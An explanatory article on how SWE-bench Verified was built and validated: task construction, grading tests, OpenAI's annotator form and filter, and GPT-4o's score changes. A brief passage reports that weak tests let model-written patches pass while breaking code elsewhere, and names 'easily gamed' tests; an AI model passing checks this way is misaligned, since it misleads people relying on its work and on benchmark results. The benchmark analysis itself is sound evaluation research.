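# Human validation of task specifications and tests in SWE-bench Verified

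## How SWE-bench grades a fix, and how a correct one can fail

SWE-bench measures how well AI systems repair and extend real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built its 2,294 tasks from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the system gets the project's code and a bug report or feature request. Its change to the code counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) announced a subset of 500 tasks, made with the benchmark's creators and reviewed by professional software developers. According to the SWE-bench website, the review was meant to ensure that the descriptions are clear, the tests correct and the tasks solvable with the information available.

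Although the tasks came from real, accepted fixes, they needed such a review because of how Jimenez and colleagues made them.

### From pull request to task

The 12 projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where each project has a repository of its files and their full history. Anyone can open an issue there to report a fault or ask for a feature. To close the issue, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code and usually to the tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks the result. If the project's maintainers approve the changes, they merge them into the project's code.

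Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests and filtered them by script. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, if its text linked it to an issue ("fixes #24", for instance) and if it changed at least one test file, which left 11,407. They then ran each candidate's tests with and without the rest of its changes, and kept it if everything installed and ran and at least one test failed without those changes and passed with them. Of the 2,294 that remained, 850 come from the web framework Django and 11 from Flask, a smaller one. Jimenez and colleagues see an advantage in how little human work the process needs, because this makes it easy to extend to new repositories. However, the process doesn't require anyone to judge whether someone new to the project could work out from the issue what the tests will check.

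Another script splits each surviving pull request in two. Changes to files with "test" or a similar word in their path become the hidden tests, and all other changes become the reference fix, the solution that the project's developers merged. The solver, usually a language model with tools for searching and editing files, gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the pull request. The median issue text is 140 words long, and the median repository has just under 1,900 files. The solver can read the repository's existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the reference fix, or the conversation in which developers and maintainers worked out the fix.

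It is not entirely clear whether the issue text includes early comments on the issue. In one passage of their appendix, Jimenez and colleagues count these comments as part of the text. In another, they describe a text made only of the issue's title and body, with early comments in a separate "hints" field that their experiments did not use. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the narrower definition, as does OpenAI. The difference matters because people often use the comments to decide what to do about a vague complaint.

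### Two sets of tests

The solver hands in a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The grading software then

1. restores the repository to its state before the pull request and installs it,
2. adds the hidden tests,
3. applies the solver's patch, with one attempt to repair the file if it is malformed,
4. runs the test files that the original pull request touched and compares the results with a stored list.

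SWE-bench grades each fix with two sets of tests. Evaluation tests, labelled FAIL_TO_PASS, fail before the reference fix and pass after it, so they are meant to show whether the solver has resolved the issue. Regression tests, labelled PASS_TO_PASS, pass both before and after the reference fix, and they show whether the solver has broken something else. The solver has to pass every test in both sets, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. A patch that fixes the reported issue but breaks one regression test therefore scores the same as no patch. A system's score is the percentage of tasks on which it passes every test.

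The median task has 51 regression tests and one evaluation test, so the only check that the issue is fixed is typically one test written by one developer.

### Why a test written for one fix can reject another

Jimenez and colleagues say that the benchmark allows novel solutions that differ from the original pull request. Those solutions must still pass the evaluation tests, which were not written to grade other people's work. A developer normally writes a test alongside the fix, to confirm that the change works and to stop anyone from undoing it later. Such a test can safely check the exact name of a new function or the exact wording of an error message, because the project has already settled on both. But a correct fix can fail the same test if whoever wrote the fix was never told the required name or wording.

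Many tests avoid the problem. OpenAI gives an example from SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, where a user reported that a function called `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The evaluation test runs `kernS` on that input and checks that it returns the right expression, so any correct fix will pass, however it is written.

The task scikit-learn-14520 comes from an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library whose `TfidfVectorizer` turns documents into tables of weighted word counts. A user noticed that one of the vectorizer's methods accepts a parameter named `copy` but ignores it and always uses `copy=False`. The user linked to the two relevant lines and asked whether they had missed something. The issue text contains nothing else, so it doesn't request any particular change, and it leaves open whether the behaviour is a mistake or intended.

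A solver could reasonably make the method obey the parameter, delete the parameter, or leave the code alone and correct the documentation. The evaluation test rejects all three. It passes only if calling the method with `copy=True` triggers a `DeprecationWarning` (Python's standard notice that a feature is being phased out), which the issue text never mentions.

Even if the solver guesses that scikit-learn wanted to retire the parameter, the test also compares the text of the warning. The warning has to state that the "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and then that backward compatibility will end in version 0.24. The developers arrived at this message in the pull request discussion, which the solver cannot see. Someone who knows the project's habits might guess the version numbers, but probably not the exact wording. OpenAI calls the task nearly impossible.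 A solver would most likely pass by having seen the merged code before, so a pass would be better evidence of memory than of skill. OpenAI concedes that models trained on internet text have probably seen much of this public material.

Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They tried to drop tasks whose tests call functions or classes that only the reference fix introduces, because such names are arbitrary and even a human developer might be unable to guess them. Their filter searches the log of the test run before the fix for `ImportError` and `AttributeError`, which Python raises when a module or object lacks a name the program tries to use. This usually catches names invented in the fix, but it misses cases where the fix invents the wording of a message. The scikit-learn test fails before the reference fix because no warning appears, and passes afterwards, which is the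 pattern the filter looks for.

### Three faults

The scikit-learn task has two faults. The issue is underspecified, meaning its text leaves unclear what a successful solution would be. The test is also overly specific: it requires a detail that the issue leaves open, so some correct fixes fail. These faults are hard to separate because whether a test is too specific depends on what the solver knows. The same test would have been fair if the user had pasted the desired warning into the issue.

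A wide test, which is similar to an overly specific one, checks functionality that the issue text never asked for. Brand and Denain found a task in which the user reports a failure with negative hours, while the tests also cover negative minutes. They counted the task as faulty, but they say they were deliberately judging very strictly. A careful developer who found the bug in the hours might well check the minutes too, and two competent reviewers could disagree about how much a solver should infer.

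A weak test has the opposite flaw and lets an incorrect fix pass. One cause is that the grading software runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues that found some model-written patches doing this. Adding tests could help, but Brand and Denain point out that if the new tests fit the reference fix too closely, they will be overly specific and only that fix will pass.

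OpenAI used nearly this same division in July 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Pro, a separate coding benchmark. It added a category for misleading prompts, which point the solver towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Correct fixes can also fail because the test environment is set up incorrectly. Old versions of a library need old versions of Python and of other packages, and if the installation goes wrong, tests fail whatever the solver wrote. Jimenez and colleagues had built one environment by hand for each release of each project, as a compromise between reliability and labour. In April 2024 the SWE-bench project announced major repairs to its grading software. For the Verified release, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators built a new version on Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, so that a task behaves the same way on any machine.

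### Who noticed first

Others also noticed these problems. OpenAI's announcement thanks Tao Lin, who "initially pointed out many of these issues", and cites *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) as concurrent work. That paper first appeared in July 2024, a month before the Verified release. It introduced a simple system that locates a fault, drafts several patches and picks one, without planning its own steps. The system was tested on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues had chosen to be more self-contained. Xia, Deng and colleagues also read all 300 issue texts alongside the reference fixes and sorted the issues by hand.

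In 10.0% of the tasks, the issue text lacked information that the solver needed. Some of these tasks required a specific function name or error message that the text didn't give, although the selection for Lite was supposed to have removed such cases. In others, the text outlined two possible solutions, but the tests accepted only one. Another 5.0% of the issue texts proposed a different solution from the one the developers later implemented, so a solver who followed the proposal could fail.

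Xia and colleagues also found that the issue text contained the exact patch in 4.3% of tasks, and that in another 9.7% it described every step of the solution in words. Brand and Denain argue that this is not a defect, since people who report bugs to open-source projects often suggest a fix and many projects ask them to. That seems right as a description of the work, but a task still measures very little if the issue gives the solution.

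Xia and colleagues removed the tasks with missing information, misleading advice or an exact patch, which left 249. Scores rose only slightly, from 32.0% to 33.7% for their own system and from 43.0% to 45.8% for the leading system, and the ranking stayed almost the same. The 51 removed tasks included giveaways, which raise a score, and near-impossible tasks, which lower it, so the small change doesn't show that the faulty tasks were harmless. The filtering was also limited because its categories describe what the issue text contains and don't directly cover whether the tests are too strict or too weak.

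A side result in the same paper suggests that the gap between issue text and accepted fix may be wider than 10%. The system writes its own test from the issue text to reproduce the reported fault, and it managed this for 213 of the 300 tasks. When Xia and colleagues applied the reference fix, only 94 of those tests registered the issue as resolved. They attribute part of the drop to issue texts with too little information for a complete test. It is hard to tell how large that part is, because GPT-4o, which wrote the tests, could also have written bad ones.

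### Why OpenAI cared about a score that was too low

OpenAI had a safety reason to worry that SWE-bench was too hard. It used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks whether its models are approaching dangerous abilities. One of the risks the framework covered in 2024 was model autonomy, and the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key component of that category's "Medium" level. A low score was therefore evidence that a model had not reached that level, but if the score was low because the tasks were impossible, the model might have been more capable than it appeared.

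Let *u* be the share of tasks that no correct fix can pass except by luck or memory, and let *p* be the share of the remaining tasks that a model solves. The model's score is then roughly (1 − *u*) × *p*, so a model that solves every fair task scores about 90% if *u* is 10% and about 70% if *u* is 30%. This can mislead someone who wants to know whether a model has reached a given threshold. It matters less for comparing two models, because both lose about the same proportion of their scores, and the stable ranking in Xia and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. Weak tests raise the score and may hide part of the loss, which makes the total harder to interpret.

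OpenAI knew that weak scaffolds, as well as faulty tasks, could cause a model to be underestimated. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it search files, edit them and run commands. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on its scaffold. Anyone can improve a scaffold later and run the evaluation again, but a better scaffold would not make a task like scikit-learn-14520 solvable. OpenAI needed people to read the tasks to find out how many had this problem.

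## What the annotators were asked

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks, a random sample of the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Three annotators separately filled in the same form for each task. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, which contains the form, states the assumptions behind the test setup: the issue text makes clear what a correct solution looks like, and the tests check for that solution and nothing unrelated. The annotators had to find the tasks where these assumptions were false.

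### Who the annotators were

Engineers at OpenAI first labelled 50 tasks themselves, until they were highly confident of the answers. They used these tasks to test every candidate, and only those who passed became annotators. Candidates also got detailed feedback during their training. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the pass mark or the number of candidates who failed. A test like this teaches people to apply the same standard, but the engineers set that standard, so the annotators could have learned to overlook whatever the engineers overlooked.

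*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark in several programming languages, followed OpenAI's guidelines but published stricter requirements for annotators. Its 68 annotators needed a relevant degree and at least two years' experience in the task's language, but only two of them reviewed each task.

OpenAI's 93 annotators filled in 5,097 forms, about 55 each. They were not necessarily experts in the projects they judged, though OpenAI gave them time to get to know each one. An issue that looks vague to a newcomer may be obvious to a regular contributor who knows how the project usually handles such things. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty. Before building a tool that labels similar tasks with language models, the team tried labelling by hand, with seven researchers and 840 tasks from another collection. The researchers often needed up to two hours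 to get used to a new project. Even with that preparation, the team concluded that labelling on a large scale is impractical without developers who actively contribute to each project.

### The two scales

The form has two main ratings, one for the issue text and one for the tests. Both run from 0 (no problem) to 3 (the worst). OpenAI gave the annotators an example task for each score.

| Label | Issue text | Example | Tests | Example |
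|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires | pylint 5201 | All possible solutions pass | sympy 13574 |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible way to read the request | sympy 18030 | Most correct solutions pass, but some unusual ones may fail | scikit-learn 12471 |
| 2 | The text is vague, and it is unclear what a successful solution would look like | scikit-learn 14520 | Some entirely reasonable solutions may fail | sympy 17022 |
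| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand the request without more information | pylint 5743 | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or they check something other than the issue | scikit-learn 14520 |

Scikit-learn 14520, the task about the ignored `copy` parameter, appears in both columns. Its text is rated 2 rather than 3 because a reader can understand what the user noticed, but it's unclear what to do about it. Its tests are rated 3 because they require a deprecation warning that the user never mentioned.

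The boundary between 1 and 2 matters most because a label of 2 or 3 from any annotator was enough to remove a task. When rating the issue text, annotators have to decide whether a gap has one sensible reading or several. When rating the tests, they have to decide whether a solution that fails is unusual or reasonable. Two annotators could agree that a test rejects any function that returns a list instead of a tuple, but disagree about whether a good engineer might return a list. Oliva and colleagues used the same scales and acknowledge that a 1 can be hard to tell from a 2.

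### Rating the issue text

Annotators began by looking briefly at the relevant code and the pull request that had resolved the issue. Then they read the issue text. OpenAI asked them to imagine an experienced engineer with access to the whole codebase but no way to ask for clarification, and to decide whether the text was clear enough for that engineer to make "a meaningful attempt at a solution".

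OpenAI told the annotators not to follow external links or read the discussion below the issue, because the solver would get only the main text. The annotators could read the issue on GitHub, where the discussion appears on the same page, so OpenAI relied on them to comply. It's also not obvious which links count as external. The two links in scikit-learn 14520 lead to lines in the project's own code. Each link contains the file name and line number, so a solver can find those lines in its copy of the repository. An annotator who ignored the links would therefore have had less information than the solver.

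The instructions didn't originally cover images. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it later told annotators to assume that any images embedded in the issue would be visible. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone revisited earlier ratings. The assumption about images doesn't hold for a model that can read only text. Such a model gets the address of a screenshot but not the picture, so an issue that depends on the screenshot would be clearer to the annotator than to the model.

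Annotators had to explain each of the two ratings in at least 100 characters. For the issue text, OpenAI asked them to refer to specific files, functions or lines of code where relevant. Most wrote more than the minimum. In a sample of 110 tasks, Oliva and colleagues found that a typical explanation was 67 words long for the issue text and 58 for the tests. They believe these explanations have helped the benchmark stay popular even though its annotators often disagreed, because anyone who doubts a rating can check the reasoning behind it.

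### Rating the tests

Next, annotators studied the reference fix and the tests from the same pull request. OpenAI reminded them that the project's developers had written these tests with one solution in mind, and asked whether every reasonable solution would pass. It told them that the most common problem it had seen was a test that relied on a function name, variable name or error message that came from the reference fix and was missing from the issue text or different there.

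*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), by researchers at Zhejiang University, describes a task with this fault. The issue in django-15869 is a request to deprecate `length_is`, a web page template filter, in favour of another filter, `length`. The reference fix raises a warning when someone uses the old filter, and the tests check the exact wording of that warning. The annotators judged the tests inadequate because a developer could deprecate the filter correctly but word the warning differently. The required change is clear from the issue, unlike in scikit-learn 14520, so the fault is only in the tests.

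A label of 3 covers tests that are overly specific, tests that are too "broad", and tests of something other than the issue. Counting these faults separately requires reading the annotators' written explanations.

### Difficulty, other problems and confidence

The last part of the form begins with difficulty. Annotators estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to understand the problem and write a solution, after a few hours with the codebase. OpenAI gave them four bands:

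- under 15 minutes, for a trivial change such as adding some assertions (checks that a condition holds) to a function
- 15 minutes to an hour, for a small change that takes some thought
- one to four hours, for substantially rewriting a function or editing several files
- more than four hours, for an obscure problem that takes a lot of research and changes more than 100 lines.

If the issue was too vague to solve, annotators could assume that someone had clarified what to do but not how to do it. Even a faulty task could therefore get a difficulty rating.

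According to Epoch AI, annotators put 39% of the 500 tasks in the final benchmark in the lowest time band, 52% in the next, and only three tasks in the highest. Epoch AI also reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found these estimates too optimistic. One likely cause is that annotators had already seen the reference fix. Much of the work in fixing a bug is finding it, and that work seems smaller to someone who knows which lines to change. Epoch AI notes in the estimates' favour that they correlate well with the length of the reference fix, which averages five changed lines for tasks in the lowest band. But the annotators could see how long the fix was, and the description of the highest band mentions a number of lines, so some correlation would appear even if they judged time poorly.

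Annotators then answered yes or no to whether there was any other major reason not to use the task, and explained a yes in a text box. They also rated their overall confidence in their answers from 1 to 5. The filter OpenAI describes uses the two severity labels and the yes-or-no answer but not the confidence rating, so a flag counted the same however confident the annotator was.

### A task without faults

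As an example of a good task, OpenAI published one annotator's answers for the SymPy task about `kernS`, the function that crashes on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue text contains a few lines of code that cause the crash, followed by the resulting error, which occurred because the program used a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. The annotator rated the text 0 because it was clear what went wrong and the example made the fault easy to reproduce. The text doesn't specify what `kernS` should return, but anyone who knows algebra can work out that it should be the same expression in SymPy's format.

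The annotator also gave the tests a 0, because the evaluation test uses the exact input from the issue. OpenAI says it hand-picked its published examples to show how much the tasks vary in quality, so this one can't show how common such clean tasks are.

### How long the work took

Oliva and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's annotation took about 2,265 engineer-hours. That is about 27 minutes for each of the 5,097 forms, but nobody seems to have measured the actual time. The current version of their paper doesn't explain the estimate. The first version, which lists the authors in a different order (Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues, 2025), calculated the cost of labelling 1,000 tasks by assuming that four people (three annotators and a moderator who decides the final label) each spend 20 minutes on every task. For 1,699 tasks, the same assumptions give 2,265.3 hours, which rounds to their estimate.

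They attribute both the 20 minutes and the moderator to OpenAI, but the February 2025 version of OpenAI's announcement mentions neither. It says that OpenAI took the most severe of the three labels. Without the moderator, the estimate falls to 1,699 hours.

Oliva and colleagues' work on their own 840 tasks provides better evidence. Two people labelled each task, which took about 882 hours in total, or roughly 32 minutes per person per task. At that pace, OpenAI's forms would have taken about 2,700 hours, so the estimate of 2,265 hours is plausible, though it rests on assumptions. Oliva and colleagues also report that all their annotators felt significant burnout from the demanding and unrewarding work.

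### Knowing the answer in advance

The order of the form could have affected the ratings of the issue text, because annotators saw the pull request first and then had to judge the text as if they hadn't. Someone who knows that the developers fixed a bug by changing one condition may think that a vague complaint obviously points to that condition. An annotator who made this mistake would give a 0 or a 1 to a text that deserved a 2, and the task could stay in the benchmark.

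Seeing the fix can also help annotators spot an unclear description. A reader who knows that scikit-learn deprecated the `copy` parameter will notice that the user never asked for this. Without the fix, the same reader might assume that the method should obey the parameter, and rate the text as clear. Hindsight is therefore most likely to hide a problem when the reference fix follows one of several natural readings of the text, and more likely to reveal one when the fix is surprising.

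Showing the pull request first was practical, because most annotators were probably new to the code and the pull request was the quickest way to find the relevant part. OpenAI could still have asked for one rating before showing it and another afterwards, to measure how much hindsight changed the answers. A third annotator doesn't solve the problem, because all three saw the pull request first and could have made the same mistake.

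Later researchers describe this rating differently. Oliva and colleagues write that annotators judged clarity from the issue description alone, without the pull request. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes the reference fix and the tests as references for judging clarity, although a task still counts as underspecified if necessary information appears only in them. The second description is closer to what OpenAI's annotators could see, though OpenAI told them to rely on the text alone.

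### Judging tests without trying them

To rate the tests, annotators had to imagine correct solutions other than the one they were shown and judge whether the tests would accept them. OpenAI didn't ask them to write an alternative fix or run anything. This works well for faults that annotators can find by reading. To find the problem in django-15869, an annotator only had to notice that the issue didn't mention the warning in the tests.

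It's harder to find a test that depends on behaviour, such as the order in which a function returns its results. The annotator has to realise that another order would be equally correct and that a sensible fix might produce it. Someone who can't think of an alternative will conclude that none exists and give the tests a 0. An annotator may also make the opposite mistake and imagine an alternative that seems reasonable but wouldn't work.

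Writing even one alternative fix per form would have made the annotators' work take much longer. They estimated that most tasks in the final benchmark would take more than 15 minutes to fix, even for an experienced engineer who had already spent hours with the code. OpenAI could instead have asked for alternative fixes on a small sample of tasks, to find out how often the annotators had missed a test that was too strict.

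Annotators also saw only some of the tests that a solver must pass. The form shows the tests from the pull request, and OpenAI describes the rating as a judgement of the evaluation tests. A solver must also pass the regression tests, but nobody asked the annotators to check whether those were fair. A regression test can be unfair if, for example, it checks an old detail that a correct fix might reasonably change.

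### Faults without a scale

The form has no rating for weak tests, which accept incorrect fixes. OpenAI put the questions about tests under the heading "False Negatives", its term for correct fixes that fail. A weak test can therefore earn the best label, 0. If the SymPy test had checked only that `kernS` no longer crashes on the reported input, the right label would be 0 because every correct fix would pass, but a fix that returned the wrong expression would pass too.

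The real test does compare the expression, but only for one input. A patch that handled this input correctly and others wrongly would pass, although a regression test might catch it. The annotator wrote that the test would "cover all possible solutions", which answers the question on the form well but doesn't show whether the test would catch a bad fix.

Annotators could report a weak test only through the yes-or-no question about other major problems. OpenAI's announcement gives "easily gamed" evaluation tests as an example of such a problem, but the form does not. An annotator who had just spent half an hour looking for overly strict tests would have had to think of weak ones unprompted. The focus on strict tests is understandable, since OpenAI was mainly worried about scores that were too low.

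Some later work, by Oliva and colleagues and by the Zhejiang researchers, hides this gap by calling the second rating "test coverage", which programmers normally use for how much of the code a set of tests exercises. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, the term includes whether the tests can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, which OpenAI's annotators didn't rate. A label of 0 means that an annotator expected correct fixes to pass, so a reader who takes it to mean that the tests are thorough will trust them too much.

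The form also has no question about whether the issue text gives away the solution, a problem Xia and colleagues had found in some SWE-bench Lite tasks. An issue that contains the finished patch would probably get a 0 because it is very clear. Oliva and colleagues added a check for suggested solutions when they built their tool.

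## From ratings to 500 tasks, and what happened to scores

Each task had three forms, each with three answers that could count against the task: a label for the issue text, a label for the tests, and a reply to the question about other major problems. OpenAI used these nine answers to decide whether to keep or remove the task.

### The filter

On each of the two scales, OpenAI took the highest of the three labels as the label for the whole task. It then removed the task if any of the following was true:

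- the issue text had a label of 2 or 3
- the tests had a label of 2 or 3
- at least one annotator had reported another major problem.

Suppose three annotators label a task's issue text 0, 0 and 1 and its tests 0, 1 and 2, and report no other problems. The highest label counts in each case, so the issue text gets a 1, which is acceptable, and the tests get a 2. OpenAI would therefore remove the task, even though two of the three annotators found nothing seriously wrong with it. The mean and median of the test labels are both 1, so using either would have kept the task.

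Taking the middle value is a common way to combine ratings. For *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a related benchmark of JavaScript tasks with images, three annotators estimated the difficulty of 100 tasks. The final estimate was the majority's choice, or the middle one if all three differed. This makes sense when people overestimate about as often as they underestimate. OpenAI was more worried about annotators missing problems, which it reasoned was easy to do, so it used the most critical rating from its three annotators.

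Removing a task if any of its three annotators flags it catches more faulty tasks but also discards more sound ones. Suppose, for illustration, that annotators err independently, and that each misses a real fault 30% of the time and wrongly flags a sound task 10% of the time. All three would then miss a fault only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), but the filter would discard 27% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). The improvement in catching faults was probably smaller in practice, because the annotators had all seen the reference fix and would have made some of the same mistakes.

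In the first version of the *SPICE* paper, Bhatia and colleagues restate the filter as requiring labels below 2 for both the text and the tests, leaving out the question about other problems. They also write that the difficulty estimates were not used in filtering, which is true of this step but not of the next.

### Two thirds of the tasks removed

At least one annotator flagged the issue text in 38.3% of the 1,699 tasks and the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed these tasks and those with other major problems, 68.3% in total or about 1,160 tasks, which left about 539.

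The first two percentages add up to 99.4%, more than the 68.3% of tasks that OpenAI removed, because the sum counts tasks with both faults twice. The difference means that at least 31.1% of tasks had both. The share is higher if OpenAI removed some tasks only for other problems, but it can't be higher than 38.3%, the share with a flagged text.

So at least four in five of the tasks with a flagged text also had flagged tests. This is expected, because almost any test will require something the text doesn't specify if the text leaves nearly everything open. Tasks with flagged tests were much less likely to have a flagged text. Between 23% and 30% of all tasks had an acceptable text but flagged tests, and someone who read only the issues would have missed them all. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) identified the clearest cases in OpenAI's data, which were 112 tasks where all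 three annotators rated the issue as clear and reported no other major problem, but expected the tests to reject correct fixes.

The published labels can be used to check OpenAI's percentages. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, a paper by Zhejiang researchers, reduced each label to acceptable (0 or 1) or severe (2 or 3) and kept only the tasks on which all three annotators agreed. All three accepted the issue text in 1,015 of the kept tasks, and apparently in another 34 that were dropped during cleaning. That leaves 650 of the 1,699 tasks, or 38.3%, in which at least one annotator gave the issue text a severe label. The same calculation for the tests gives 1,039 tasks, or 61.2%, which differs from OpenAI's figure by one task.

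OpenAI flagged 38.3% of issue texts, while Xia and colleagues had found missing or misleading information in 15% of SWE-bench Lite tasks. These figures are not directly comparable because Lite was a selection of more self-contained tasks, and Xia and colleagues reached one verdict per task, whereas OpenAI flagged a task if any of its three annotators objected. All three objected to only a minority of the flagged tasks, so the 38.3% is not an estimate of how many SWE-bench issues are too vague to solve.

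### Choosing 500 from 539

OpenAI had about 39 more surviving tasks than the 500 it needed. It kept as many as possible of those that annotators expected to take more than an hour, and chose the rest at random from the quicker ones. In the final set, 196 tasks were expected to take under 15 minutes, 259 between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 more than an hour.

Verified has far fewer long tasks than SWE-bench, even with this preference for them. The percentages in the table come from *SWE-bench Multimodal*, and the last column converts them to approximate task counts. This gives 194 tasks in the lowest band, close to OpenAI's count of 196.

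| Estimated time to fix | SWE-bench (1,699 rated) | Lite (231 rated) | Verified (500) | Tasks that reached Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 37.7% | 38.8% | 194 of 416 (47%) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 56.3% | 52.2% | 261 of 906 (29%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 6.1% | 8.4% | 42 of 330 (13%) |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3 of 48 (6%) |

Nearly half of the quickest tasks reached Verified, but only about one in eight of the tasks over an hour did. The final random draw can't explain this gap, because it removed only about 39 tasks, all from the quicker bands. If OpenAI kept every long task that passed its filter, the filter removed about 88% of the tasks over an hour and 63% of the rest.

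The size of the fixes is a more likely cause of this pattern than vague issue texts, which shouldn't have produced it directly because the time estimates set vagueness aside. A longer fix involves more decisions, and its tests can depend on any of them. The counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* fit this explanation. The reference fix averaged 78 lines where all three annotators found the tests too strict or badly aimed, and 14 lines where all three accepted them. The corresponding averages for ratings of the issue texts were 74 and 26 lines.

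Brand and Denain point out that the screening also removes tasks that a developer could have solved with more context, such as a conversation with the person who reported the problem. Working developers often get vague requests and have to find out what the other person wants. A benchmark with automatic grading can't easily include that part of the job, so Verified tests what a system can do once someone has written the request clearly.

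Brand and Denain also report that nearly half of the 500 tasks come from Django, which had supplied 37% of SWE-bench, and that the five largest projects supply over 80%. About half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. They cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. A score on Verified therefore mostly measures success at fixing small bugs in a few well-known Python projects.

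### What a label of 1 lets through

The filter allowed tasks with some problems, although OpenAI describes the 500 tasks as "verified to be non-problematic". It accepted a label of 1, which on OpenAI's form covers task descriptions with "some blanks to fill in" and tests that may reject unusual solutions.

Under this rule, a task stays in if all three annotators give it a 1 on both scales, meaning they agree that it has small flaws. But a task that gets a 0 from two annotators and a 2 from the third is removed, although most of its reviewers thought it was perfect. The rule works well for removing tasks that somebody considered seriously flawed. It wasn't meant to remove slightly ambiguous ones, so a solver can still lose points on Verified for correct but unusual solutions.

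"Verified" therefore means that three trained developers read the task and none of them reported a serious fault. Later audits still found serious faults among the 500 tasks. A task left out of Verified isn't necessarily bad, since 595 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench were outside the random sample and nobody rated them.

OpenAI expects the average software engineer to score below 100%. The time estimates are for someone who can work out the solution.

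### GPT-4o before and after

When OpenAI released Verified, it reported that GPT-4o, then one of its leading models, solved 33.2% of the tasks (166 of 500), compared with 16% of SWE-bench. Both scores used Xia and colleagues' scaffold, Agentless, which did best among the open-source scaffolds OpenAI tried. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o solved 23% of Verified with another scaffold, SWE-agent, so changing the scaffold could move the score by about ten percentage points on the same tasks.

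The rise from 16% to 33.2% is too large to be due to chance. A score of about a third on 500 tasks has a sampling margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way. The model and the scaffold were the same, so the main change was in the tasks.

The grading software might also have changed between the two scores, since OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the new Docker version for both. If the 16% came from the older software, more reliable installation could explain some of the rise.

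OpenAI concluded that the rise in scores generally confirmed its suspicion that SWE-bench underestimated what AI systems could do. But a higher score alone can't show this, because removing hard tasks would also raise the score, even if those tasks were all fair.

### Did the tasks only get easier?

OpenAI raised this objection itself and accepted that the shift towards quicker tasks might explain part of the rise. The percentages in the table limit how large that part can be.

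The under-15-minute band is the only time band whose share of tasks grew after the filtering, from 24.5% to 38.8%, a factor of 1.58. Assuming GPT-4o's solve rate within each band stayed the same, the new mix would help most if GPT-4o had solved tasks only in that band. Its score would then have grown by the same factor, from 16% to about 25%, which leaves about eight points of the rise unexplained.

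In a more realistic case, GPT-4o would solve 30% of the quickest tasks, 14% of those that take up to an hour, 6% of those that take up to four hours and none of the longest, which would give it a score of 16% on SWE-bench. The same rates would give it 19.5% on the mix of tasks in Verified. These rates are invented to match the 16% total, but any plausible set gives a similar answer, so most of the rise has to come from higher scores within the time bands.

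OpenAI averaged the results of all the scaffolds it had tested and compared the datasets separately for each time band. Scores within each band were higher on Verified than on SWE-bench, as expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks from every band. Scores within each band seemed to be the same on Lite as on SWE-bench.

The comparison with Lite strengthens the argument because Lite had undergone almost the same shift as Verified, with 38% of its tasks under 15 minutes and 6% over an hour. If a quicker mix were enough to raise scores within the bands, Lite's scores within them should have been higher too. OpenAI also notes that scores rose less from Lite to Verified than from SWE-bench to Verified. One would expect this if the easier mix accounts for some of the rise and the human review for the rest.

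The evidence is weaker for long tasks. Verified has only 45 tasks of more than an hour, so solving one more raises that score by more than two points. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, using default settings or the closest documented ones it could find. Averaging several scaffolds reduces some of the random variation from single runs, but it doesn't make up for the small number of tasks, because every scaffold attempted the same 45. OpenAI acknowledges that the effect is clearest in the two quickest bands, which contain most of the tasks.

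The time bands are also rough. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers fix four tasks from the under-15-minute band, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to judge the whole band by, and the engineers may not have known the projects well. Still, if a band contains tasks of such different lengths, the filter could have removed the harder ones, which would raise scores in that band even if all the removed tasks were solvable. This probably happened to some extent, since annotators objected most to tasks with long fixes.

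But it probably doesn't explain everything, because Lite also favoured small, self-contained tasks and its scores within the bands hardly changed. The 2024 results suggest that Verified is easier than SWE-bench because it has both fewer long tasks and fewer unfair ones. OpenAI's figures don't show exactly how much each contributed.

### How often GPT-4o solved the removed tasks

If the filter had removed only impossible tasks, GPT-4o should have solved almost none of them. OpenAI doesn't report a score for the removed tasks, but the published figures are enough to estimate one.

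At 16%, GPT-4o would have solved about 272 of the 1,699 tasks in the sample. At 33.2%, it would have solved about 179 of the 539 that survived. The other 93 solutions must belong to the 1,160 removed tasks, which gives a rate of about 8%. In one line:

(0.16 − 0.317 × 0.332) / 0.683 ≈ 0.08

By this estimate, about a third of the tasks that GPT-4o could solve were tasks that OpenAI then removed.

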